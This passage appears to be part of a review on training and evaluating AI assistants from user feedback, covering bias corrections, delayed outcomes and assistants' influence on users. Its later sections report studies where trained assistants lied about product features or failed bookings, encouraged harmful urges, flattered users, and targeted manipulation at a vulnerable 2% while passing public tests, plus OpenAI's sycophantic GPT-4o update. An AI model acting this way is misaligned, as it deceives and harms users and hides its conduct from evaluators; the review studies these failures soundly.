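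The simulation also seems to leave out the second problem. As the paper describes it, a random share of the good responses counted as copied, and bad responses never did. Good factual answers and good small talk therefore had the same chance of being copied, which is easier than the situation that motivated the method. Dissatisfied users were less inclined to act, but this didn't change the log, because a bad response appears as uncopied whether or not the user acts.

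Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train assistants for safety. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, an LLM judge rated 92.6% of one assistant's responses safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 90.6% for the best earlier method and 83.8% for the simple rule. The simulated users copied safe responses, but real users who ask for something harmful would be more likely to copy the response that provides it.

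### Reweighting by topic

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, published a different correction in May 2026. Their aim is to estimate what share of an assistant's responses are satisfactory, without producing a reward for each one. Their software groups prompts into topics, estimates satisfaction within each topic, and weights each topic by its share of all traffic instead of its share of the feedback:

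Q = sum over topics c of (n_c / N) × q_c

Here n_c is the number of responses on a topic, N is the total and q_c is the estimated share that satisfied users.

In an invented example, 9,000 writing requests draw 90 reactions, of which 81 are positive, and 1,000 coding requests draw 100, of which 50 are positive. Pooling all the reactions gives 69% satisfaction. Weighting each topic by its share of requests gives 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 86%, because coding draws just over half the reactions but makes up only a tenth of the requests. A Bayesian model also pulls topics with very few reactions toward the average, so that three negative reactions aren't treated as proof that a whole topic is going badly.

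This works if satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to react. If they aren't, each topic has the same problem as the table of identical logs above. The log provides two counts, positive and negative, but there are three unknowns: the satisfaction rate, how likely satisfied users are to react, and how likely dissatisfied users are to react. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add prior beliefs about how people react. By default, they assume that about 7% of satisfied users react and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with a wide margin around both figures.

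The evaluation of the method used 20,000 responses from UltraFeedback and counted a response as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. Simulated users then rated responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and in the main test dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to react as satisfied ones. The software dropped nearly half of the responses because it could not assign them to a topic, leaving 10,232 in 18 topics.

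| Method | Estimated satisfaction (true value 62.5%) |
|---|---|
| Share of positive thumbs | 26.2% |
| Topic reweighting alone | 36.4% |
| Topic reweighting with priors about reactions | 54.8% (95% interval 37.6% to 72.0%) |

Topic reweighting alone removed little of the error, because most of the bias came from dissatisfaction within topics. Adding the priors brought the estimate within eight points. In 50 repetitions, the interval always contained the true value, but it was typically about 40 points wide, and the central estimate was too low 45 times. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to react, the priors did harm: the estimate was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain share of positive thumbs. (The abstract puts the plain share's error at 25 to 43 points across all settings, which doesn't match the paper's own results of 2.5 to 43.)

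The priors suited the simulation unusually well. Satisfied simulated users reacted 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the topic, and the 7% prior is the midpoint of that range. The same prior would be far off in Cider Chat, where users gave a thumb rating on only 0.6% of turns.

For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan recommend setting the priors from the observed number of thumbs, assuming that about half of the responses are satisfactory. For the log with 16 positive and 20 negative signals, this gives propensities of 3.2% and 4%. Dividing the counts by these propensities gives 500 satisfactory responses out of 1,000, so the central guess is the same as the developer's starting assumption. They argue that the wide margins are enough to cover the error for true values between 30% and 70%, but the true value in that example was 80%.

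The paper opens with a real deployment in which quality was 34% when estimated from feedback and 83% after correction. Those figures come from an earlier disclosure by Morandi and a colleague, and the core method in that disclosure reweights topics without using the priors. In the new simulations, the interval from that method missed the true value in all 50 repetitions.

### Making feedback easier to give

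A developer can also change who reacts by redesigning the product. In a project with eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features (*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, 2026). Eight had no feedback tool. The others almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Some asked for both on the web but only for negative feedback on mobile, which would make mobile users look less satisfied than they are.

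Frik and colleagues had 24 eBay employees assess existing tools and then watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. Everyone noticed thumbs placed below a response, but some missed thumbs laid over an image. Participants disagreed about whether a thumb rated the latest response or the whole feature, and some who were reporting a serious harm skipped the thumbs because they took them for a simple vote. The recommendations include:

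- visible thumbs directly below the response, with a label saying what they rate;
- the same form on mobile and web;
- six to eight optional reasons for positive as well as negative feedback, plus a text box;
- a separate route for reporting serious problems.

These changes would plausibly make the labels clearer and reduce the bias toward complaints. But Frik and colleagues didn't measure whether the prototype raised the response rate or led different people to respond, and their 13 testers had volunteered for a paid interview.

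A longer feedback form yields more detail from fewer people. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026), which isn't about AI, models the number of ratings as the number of customers asked, times the items each one rates, times the completion rate. If 20% of 1,000 customers would rate one item but only 8% would rate five, the shorter form collects 200 ratings from 200 people, while the longer one collects 400 from 80. The company can also choose which items each customer sees, so that unpopular items get enough ratings. An AI assistant's developer could similarly request feedback on languages or tasks that rarely draw a reaction.

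### Asking users at random

Asking users directly for feedback can greatly raise response rates. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), participants agreed to give feedback as part of the study procedure and submitted 96 reports from 111 conversations. This isn't an exact response rate, because one report could cover several conversations. Ordinary users also haven't agreed to give feedback.

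A developer can ask users about a random sample of responses, for example "Did this do what you needed?" Random selection prevents satisfaction from affecting who gets the question, though it can still affect who answers. Suppose the assistant that satisfies 80% of users shows the question after 1,000 responses, and 60% of satisfied users and 80% of dissatisfied users answer. That makes 480 positive and 160 negative answers, or 75% satisfaction, which is much closer to the true 80% than the 44% from voluntary reactions.

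The developer can also work out how wrong the 75% could be. If all 360 people who didn't answer were dissatisfied, the true figure would be 48%, and if all were satisfied, it would be 84%. With only 36 voluntary reactions to 1,000 responses, the same calculation gives a range of 2% to 98%.

The survey answers also help estimate how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to react on their own, which the log doesn't record. If 75% of responses are satisfactory and every 1,000 responses draw 16 positive and 20 negative reactions, then about 2.1% of satisfied users and 8% of dissatisfied ones react. The developer could use these rates to weight the much larger log of voluntary reactions, and repeat the survey after changing the interface.

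Few published studies have tested asking chat assistant users about randomly chosen responses, so it is uncertain how often this annoys people or produces careless answers. Choosing responses at random would put most of the questions to heavy users. A developer can count people equally by choosing users first and then one response from each. Even then, the sample can't include people who avoid the product. A company that doesn't train on its business customers' conversations would also need those customers' permission to train on their answers.

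## Immediate reactions compared with later outcomes

Asking a random sample of users whether a response helped would fill many gaps in a log, but most people would answer within moments of reading the response. The property manager from the earlier example could say by then whether the email to the tenant read well, but wouldn't know until Thursday whether it got the plumber into the flat.

Researchers can measure how well an assistant served someone in four ways.

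| Measure | What it records | The property manager's case |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reaction | What the user does or says on reading the response | The manager types "thanks" |
| Task result | How good the finished work is, according to a test or a grader | The email gives the right day and time |
| Later result | What came of the work, or what the user learned from it | The tenant is home on Thursday |
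| Judgment on reflection | What the user thinks after learning facts they lacked at the time | The manager hears that the tenant found the email curt, and wishes they had kept a pleasantry |

The judgment users make on reflection, once they know the later result, comes closest to their informed interest. It is also the hardest to collect, and few experiments collect more than two of the four measures from the same people.

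### Better essays from an assistant that people liked less

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested an assistant that makes people plan before it writes. The Microsoft researchers had 297 people write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work. For the first brief, about half, chosen at random, used an ordinary chat window next to a document. The others first filled in panels about their message, reader and the result they wanted, then chose an approach and a structure from options generated for their request. Everyone wrote the second brief with the ordinary chat window.

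An LLM judge scored first briefs written with the panels 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4 (0.29 standard deviations). People who had used the panels also wrote better second briefs, by 0.21 standard deviations, and took no longer than the control group. Three days later, 65% of them could say what their first brief had been about, compared with 46% of the control group. Only 159 people answered this follow-up, and the estimate is very imprecise. Yet the panel users had rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and reported more mental effort and less control.

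The low rating may have been reasonable. The panels added more than 11 minutes to a 16-minute task, for a small improvement in a brief that nobody would use. Human raters saw a larger improvement in the 107 briefs they read (0.44 points), but they saw the original formatting, so the extra headings in briefs written with the panels may have influenced their scores. A developer would remove the panels if training on helpfulness ratings but keep them if training on essay scores. The experiment doesn't show which choice the participants would endorse, because nobody told them the scores and asked again.

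### Approval, accuracy and a null result

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered evidence or a good reason. Two agreeable versions were instructed to validate the user, one mildly and the other even at the expense of facts. The baseline had no special instructions.

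The table shows accuracy on factual questions after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for another answer. The satisfaction scores come from 200 people who each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one version of the AI. The writing scores come from 198 other people, who drafted two emails, got feedback from the AI and revised them.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective (five-point scale) | Improvement in writing (scale of 0 to 5) |
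|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

People liked the most accurate version least and also found it less respectful. But the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions (p = 0.959). The estimated difference between the objective version and the baseline was 0.03 points (95% interval −0.13 to 0.18), so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. The emails, which were complaints about the wrong headphones and a noisy neighbor, may have been too easy to write for the kind of feedback to matter.

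No one in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer. The accuracy scores, ratings and writing scores come from three different tasks, and the policy questions had no agreed answer. The objective version may also have lost points for its tone. For a developer, the bottom rows are perhaps more worrying than the top one, because the strongly agreeable version gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure, yet its ratings were not significantly different from the baseline's. Ratings from conversations like these would not have exposed the problem.

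### What users think when they know more

*Who's in Charge?* also examines ratings from users who regretted what they did. Its four researchers, two at Anthropic, classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had rated. They flagged conversations that risked giving the user false beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. The paper reports that the flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average where users had acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had written and soon regretted it.

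Part of that drop follows from the method, since the classifier recognizes such cases largely by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who expresses regret is unlikely to click thumbs up. There is also no record of how the same users would have rated different advice. The contrast still makes sense, because people who send a bad message often see the damage within hours, while people who adopt a false belief may never come across anything that corrects it.

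Assistants aren't trained directly on raw user ratings. The researchers wrote 360 test prompts and used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, to choose among up to 32 responses to each. Choosing the highest-scoring response didn't change the share of disempowering responses much, so the reward model was less biased than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but didn't correct the problem.

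In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked users directly for their judgment on reflection. The 52 participants donated 140,834 messages they had sent to AI assistants since December 2022. A language model labeled requests about subjective personal matters by whether the user wanted to be told what to think or do (which the researchers call oracle use) or wanted help working it out. Each participant then saw charts of their own habits, with examples from their conversations.

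All but one participant accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. Only 12 had correctly named their most frequent kind of request beforehand. Asked about their overall AI use, 23 said it was more than they would like, 25 said it was about right and 4 wanted to use AI more. Asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI as an oracle.

These are intentions, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether anyone followed through. Contrasting "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself" may also have made the first sound worse, though the researchers tried to keep the wording neutral. The participants weren't rejecting particular answers. Someone can be happy with each of a hundred pieces of advice and still dislike having asked so often, which a label on a single response can't capture.

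### Programming: acceptance, speed and survival

Programming allows a closer comparison, because tests can check the code immediately and a project keeps a history of every change. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), 243 programmers, most of them students, solved short tasks alone or with one of several models that are now obsolete. On average, people with the larger of two CodeLlama models finished a task 64 seconds faster than people without AI, while people with the smaller model took 10 seconds longer. Yet programmers accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller one's.

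Neither the 64-second gain nor the gap in acceptance was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that acceptance can favor the wrong model. Later edits matched the speeds better, since code from the larger model was more likely to remain unchanged in the minute after it was accepted. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it.

Developers can also be wrong about whether a tool saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial by METR, an AI evaluation group. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had sped them up, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

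That slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) began a new trial with newer tools in August 2025. In the raw estimates, tasks took 18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% held back tasks for that reason. The developers who valued AI most were therefore the hardest to include in the trial. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others.

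In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked respondents how much AI changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. The others may be right this time, but the survey has no measured outcome to compare their answers with.

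Developers can track how long code lasts after a project accepts it, and Cursor reports how many of its agent's edits persist. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source repositories. When each contribution counted equally, lines from AI agents were 17% less likely to be changed at any given moment than human lines in the same repository.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then reported 88 analyses testing how far such results depend on the method. For tools that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed that Devin's code changed sooner than human code.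 But one commit often changes many lines in the same repository, and after the researchers accounted for this, only 3 comparisons showed the same result. Within repositories, they found no difference.

A line of code may survive because it works or because nobody uses that part of the program, and people often rewrite useful code to extend it. To use survival as a label of quality, a developer would also have to know why each line changed. Rahman and colleagues found that language models agreed with human labels of why code changed about as well as two people agreed with each other (kappa = 0.69 to 0.72). Keyword rules did much worse (0.38).

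### The case for early signals

Some immediate signals are useful, particularly when they are tied to what the user was trying to do. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) compared two signals about machine-translated product titles on eBay. About 148,000 star ratings from shoppers didn't correlate with ratings from bilingual experts (−0.05), although the experts barely agreed with one another. Using the star ratings directly as a reward worked no better than using randomized ratings.

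The other signal came from searches. If someone typed "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a product, the system rewarded a title translation that used "candado" over one that used "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. The shopper was looking for a lock and had no reason to judge the translation. Training with this reward raised a measure of how well titles matched search terms to 68.1, compared with 63.2 for training on the same translations without it. BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, rose only from 34.4 to 34.5. The untrained system had a BLEU score of 28.4, so most of the improvement in BLEU came from training on product titles rather than from the shoppers' behavior.

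User reactions such as edits and regenerations arrive within seconds, can be traced to a single response and accumulate in the hundreds of thousands. Outcomes come later, and most are private. A property manager who uses an email program to arrange a visit, for example, has no reason to tell it whether the tenant was home. Outcomes also have many causes. Suppose a better style of explanation raises the share of students who react well from 50% to 60%, but raises the share who pass an exam a month later from 50% to only 51%, because teaching and revision also affect the result. A standard test would need about 390 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first difference, and about 39,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the second.

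Waiting for long-term results may not change the decision. At a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, described by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), most participants thought it rare for a product change to help in the short run but hurt in the long run. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) analyzes 200 experiments at Netflix and reports that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. It argues that the extra experiments a company can run in the time saved are worth the loss in reliability.

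However, the workshop's exceptions include changes to content quality. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks but overtook the comparison group's within three months. Flattery and confident guessing in an assistant are plausibly more like clickbait than like a redesigned menu. The platforms also mostly measured long-term outcomes by continued use and revenue, which can rise even when a product serves its users badly.

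### Crediting an outcome to one response

A developer who learns the outcome may still not know which response led to it. Suppose a user asks an assistant ten questions while planning a house move and later reports that the move went well. One response gave the wrong parking rules, but the user ignored it. Labeling all ten responses as good would reward that response too.

The developer can instead randomly vary one kind of response, such as whether the assistant asks about the budget first, and compare outcomes across many users. The effects of the other nine responses, the weather and the movers then average out. This shows which version works better overall but not whether a particular response helped a particular person, and it requires the large samples calculated above.

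Benefits can also appear in a different conversation. In the Microsoft experiment, the planning panels improved briefs that people wrote afterward with an ordinary assistant. A system that labeled each conversation by its own result would have credited the improvement to the ordinary assistant.

### Calibrating early signals on known outcomes

A surrogate index combines the two kinds of data by predicting a late outcome from early signals. The developer starts with past users whose outcomes are known and fits a model, μ(S, X), which gives the average outcome for users with early signals S and background X. In a new experiment, the developer can then estimate the long-term effect without waiting for it:

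estimated effect = average μ(S, X) with the new version − average μ(S, X) with the old version

In an invented example, an assistant drafts job applications. In the past, 60% of users who accepted its draft got an interview, compared with 30% of those who didn't. A new version raises acceptance from 50% to 60%. The predicted interview rate rises from 45% (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30) to 48% (0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.30).

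*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists what has to hold for this to work:

- Within each background group, nothing else that affects the signals or outcomes may influence which version a user gets, as when the developer assigns versions at random.
- The link between signals and outcomes must be the same for the past users and the new ones.
- The version must affect the outcome only through the early signals.

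The last condition is easy to violate with an assistant. If the new version gains acceptances by writing drafts that flatter the applicant and annoy employers, perhaps only 50% of accepted drafts lead to an interview. The true interview rate is then 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 42%, which is three points lower than before, although the index predicts a three-point gain.

Hidden traits cause errors too. People with plenty of free time use a service more both this week and next year, so early use can look like a cause of later use when it isn't. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an index built on such data exaggerates long-term effects. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora in which several methods based on observational data misjudged the effect of advertising, sometimes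 even its direction. They prefer to learn the link between early and later outcomes from past long-run experiments, but few companies have run enough of them.

The approach can still work better than optimizing the early measure directly. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), index-based estimates of the effect on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from the real ones after the first month. A policy that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

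An assistant's developer could start with a small follow-up. Suppose the developer estimates from early signals that 70% of 10,000 users were well served. A month later, the developer contacts a random 400 of them, including people who had shown no reaction. The early signals also gave an estimate of 70% for this group, but the follow-up finds that the true figure is 62%. The developer should then lower the overall estimate by eight points, and can look for the kinds of response where the predictions were furthest off. The difficult part is getting answers. In the Microsoft study, only about half of the participants came back after three days, even with a prize draw.

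Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the outcome instead of waiting for it. In their main test, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers on products whose features only the chatbot could see. A purchase that didn't meet the shopper's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When the simulated shoppers rated the advice immediately, training on those ratings raised their satisfaction, but their true score fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

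When the shoppers learned whether their purchase met the requirement before rating the advice, satisfaction and the true score rose together. The chatbot trained this way also did better in a smaller study with human participants. The method works because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making a false promise about it. But the simulator in this experiment could look up every product's true features. Developers have no such data on whether a tenant will be home or an employer will like a cover letter, so a simulated outcome in those cases is only a model's guess.

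## How assistants change the behavior that later labels them

Using an assistant can change how people react to its output. Someone who has relied on a drafting tool for a year may check its emails less carefully than they did in the first week. If they make fewer edits as a result, the same draft gets a better label even though it is no more useful to them.

Training on user behavior creates a loop. A response affects what the user believes, wants or bothers to check. The user's next action becomes a label, and training makes responses like those with favorable labels more common. The effect on users can grow with each round, even if nobody at the company intends it.

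Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users and gives each one response. Half of the users are easygoing and approve 80% of responses, while the other half are demanding and approve 40%, so overall approval is 60%. It could rise to 70% in at least three ways:

- The responses get better, and each group approves 10 percentage points more of them.
- The responses stay the same, but users get used to their faults or stop checking, and each group approves 10 points more.
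- Two-thirds of the demanding users leave. The 667 people who remain approve 467 responses, which is 70%, although no response has improved and nobody has changed their mind.

A developer who counts users would notice that people had left, unless new, easygoing users had replaced them. Better responses and lower user standards are harder to tell apart because they can produce identical logs.

### Learners that gain by changing their own data

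*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that alter the data they later receive. Its main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, by driving away readers who are hard to predict, or by changing readers' interests. Altering later data can also be good, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

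Whether a system exploits these opportunities depends partly on the training method. The researchers built a repeated game in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. They wanted learners that considered only the current round and so would never cooperate. A basic learning method produced such learners. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. With this addition, learners often cooperated, because those that happened to cooperate scored higher and were more likely to be copied.

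A company may do something similar if it trains on immediate reactions and then keeps whichever version performs best in a week-long live test. A version can win that test because of how it changes users' later behavior, even though the training reward never measured that effect. Companies compare far fewer versions than population-based training does, so the selection is probably weaker.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service and programmed its users to become more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and changed the mix of users faster. The experiment shows that a training method can amplify a recommender's influence on users, but it doesn't measure how easily real people are influenced.

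### Which version of the user counts

If an assistant can change what a user wants, the developer has to decide whether to satisfy the user's earlier or later wishes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express the problem with a small change to the usual training objective. The value of a series of steps is:

sum over t of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

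Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the system's action, and R is the reward. The new symbol, θ, stands for the user's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the developer has to choose which θ to use when judging each step.

In one of their examples, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each moment does best by converting him. The table shows what happens under other choices.

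| Whose judgment counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it has at least three steps |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if it has only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone if he starts as a nonbeliever, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one |
| Every possible Bob's, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Nothing |

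Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that it often rules out doing anything. They liken standard training on human comparisons to the objective in the second row, because people judge a response after it has affected them.

A developer who chooses the user's informed interest as the standard favors one version of the user over the others and has to defend that choice. Even a well-chosen standard can lead to a result the user later dislikes. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and he then hates the life. Banning all influence would be too strict, since people use tutors and therapists partly to change.

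### Changing the words and keeping the idea

An assistant's draft may affect what a user wants to write, so the edited text may not show what they wanted before they saw the draft. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied people writing short opinion pieces on whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, an assistant built on GPT-3 and instructed to take one side suggested how to continue. The researchers interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions to them, and analyzed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment, 462 of them without AI.

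The suggestions often interrupted writers who were still working out what to say. Many then switched from developing their own point to deciding whether they agreed with the assistant's. After accepting a suggestion, they often kept its framing but changed its wording, for example by replacing "however" with "but". One writer said, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." Writers felt in control because they could always change the text. Yet one writer who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

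The logs show a similar pattern. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it, and 1.65 times the odds of covering it in words they typed themselves. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on the text so far, so the topic may have been the writer's idea. The differences between groups are better evidence. Compared with people who wrote without AI, those with the critical assistant wrote more about harms such as addiction and bullying, and those with the positive assistant wrote more about benefits such as connecting with people around the world.

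A less opinionated assistant would probably steer people less. But when a draft does steer someone, their edits may not show it. Suppose a writer is swayed by a draft's argument and changes only the word "however". A developer who treats changed words as rejected and unchanged words as approved would conclude that the writer dislikes "however" and has no objection to the argument.

### Two kinds of personalization

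Two experiments published in January 2026 seem to disagree about whether personalizing a writing assistant is good for its users. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 46 people read two articles on a controversial topic and wrote an essay with suggestions from GPT-4.1. One group got suggestions based on the full articles. The other got suggestions based only on the passages each person had highlighted, and the participants knew this.

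In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) personalized style instead. Their 176 participants wrote an email without AI, then a proposal and a cover letter, in varying order, with one-sentence suggestions from GPT-4o. Half of the participants received suggestions that imitated the style of a writing sample they had supplied.

| Effect of personalization | Using the person's highlights | Using the person's style |
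|---|---|---|
| AI-written share of the final text | Rose from 71% to 92% | Rose by 5 percentage points |
| Edits per person | Fell from 1,847 to 588 | No significant change |
| Feeling of ownership (seven-point scale) | Fell from 4.8 to 3.7 | Rose by 0.43 |
| Quality of the text | Not measured | No significant change |

The fall from 1,847 edits to 588 with the highlights system probably came mostly from people writing less, and it doesn't show that the suggestions needed less correction. The count includes every addition, deletion and change people made while writing, including those to their own sentences. The average lengths and AI shares suggest that people in the highlights group wrote only about 30 words of their essays themselves, compared with about 150 in the other group. The share of accepted AI words that people revised didn't differ significantly between the groups, and neither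 did satisfaction. The highlights group also reported a lower sense of autonomy, 4.4 out of 7 compared with 5.4.

In the style experiment, the personalized group used more of the AI's text and felt that the result was more their own. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a better fit with each writer's voice. But only that group had supplied a writing sample, and contributing it may itself have increased their sense of ownership. Personalization also made up for less than half of the ownership lost when people moved from the unassisted email to the AI-assisted tasks, although those tasks were different kinds of writing.

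The experiments don't contradict each other, because one restricted what the assistant could write about and the other changed how it wrote. Greater use of AI text came with a weaker sense of ownership in one experiment and a stronger sense in the other, so a developer can't tell just from how much AI text people use whether they feel that a text is theirs.

### When fewer edits mean a better draft

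When users edit drafts less, that is good evidence that the drafts have improved, as long as users check them as carefully as before and seeing a draft hasn't changed what they want. But if an assistant is trained to reduce editing, any drop in editing counts as success, whatever the cause.

A developer can test whether users have become less careful by keeping an old version of the assistant unchanged and letting it write a small random share of the drafts, without telling users which version they got. Suppose the old version's drafts averaged an edit cost of 0.50 in January. In June, the new version's drafts average 0.30, but the old version's have also fallen, to 0.40. Half of the drop from 0.50 to 0.30 comes from the new drafts and half from changes in the users or their requests.

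This test can't show whether the drafts are steering people, because a one-sided draft that users find agreeable will need few edits and beat the old version. To detect steering, the developer needs to compare the final texts with what similar people write without assistance.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

An assistant that can tell its users apart may learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, using KTO and thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels that another model generated. The conversations covered four situations:

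- Users with a harmful urge, such as a temptation to use drugs, wanted encouragement. The assistant learned to give it.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The assistant learned to leave out the risks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views. The assistant learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

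The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In the first situation, the researchers also ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice. The assistant learned to recognize the 2% from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. These descriptions implied that the users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the assistant also learned to target them without that hint.

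An assistant can raise its overall approval by giving bad advice only to the users who tend to approve of it, and developers might miss this. Suppose, hypothetically, that 980 of 1,000 users approve of sound advice 70% of the time and bad advice 20% of the time. The other 20 approve of sound advice 10% of the time and bad advice 90% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice earns 688 approvals, and giving everyone bad advice earns 214. Giving bad advice to the 20 and sound advice to everyone else earns 704. Overall approval rises from 68.8% to 70.4%, which looks like a small, ordinary improvement.

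Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before training, because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered its behavior.

The simulated users were designed to reward harmful responses, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. Its models were also small, with up to 27 billion parameters, and dated from 2024. The study of rated Claude conversations found that real users can also approve of conversations that risk misleading them, although the reward model tested there was less biased.

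### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had learned too much from users' approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

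OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later account, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, says that OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the update's changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* explains that the existing reward signals had kept sycophancy in check.

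According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary of the episode, evaluations before the update's release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI had asked testers to focus on tone and style but hadn't told them to look for sycophancy. Some felt the model was slightly "off", but users in live comparisons liked it, and OpenAI released the update.

The live comparisons were a poor check on the new reward because they too depended on users' short-term approval. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up clicks by flattering people would probably do well in them. The testers' unease was separate evidence, but OpenAI gave it less weight.

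OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when it uses feedback, and to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. It also said it would pay more attention in its safety work to people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

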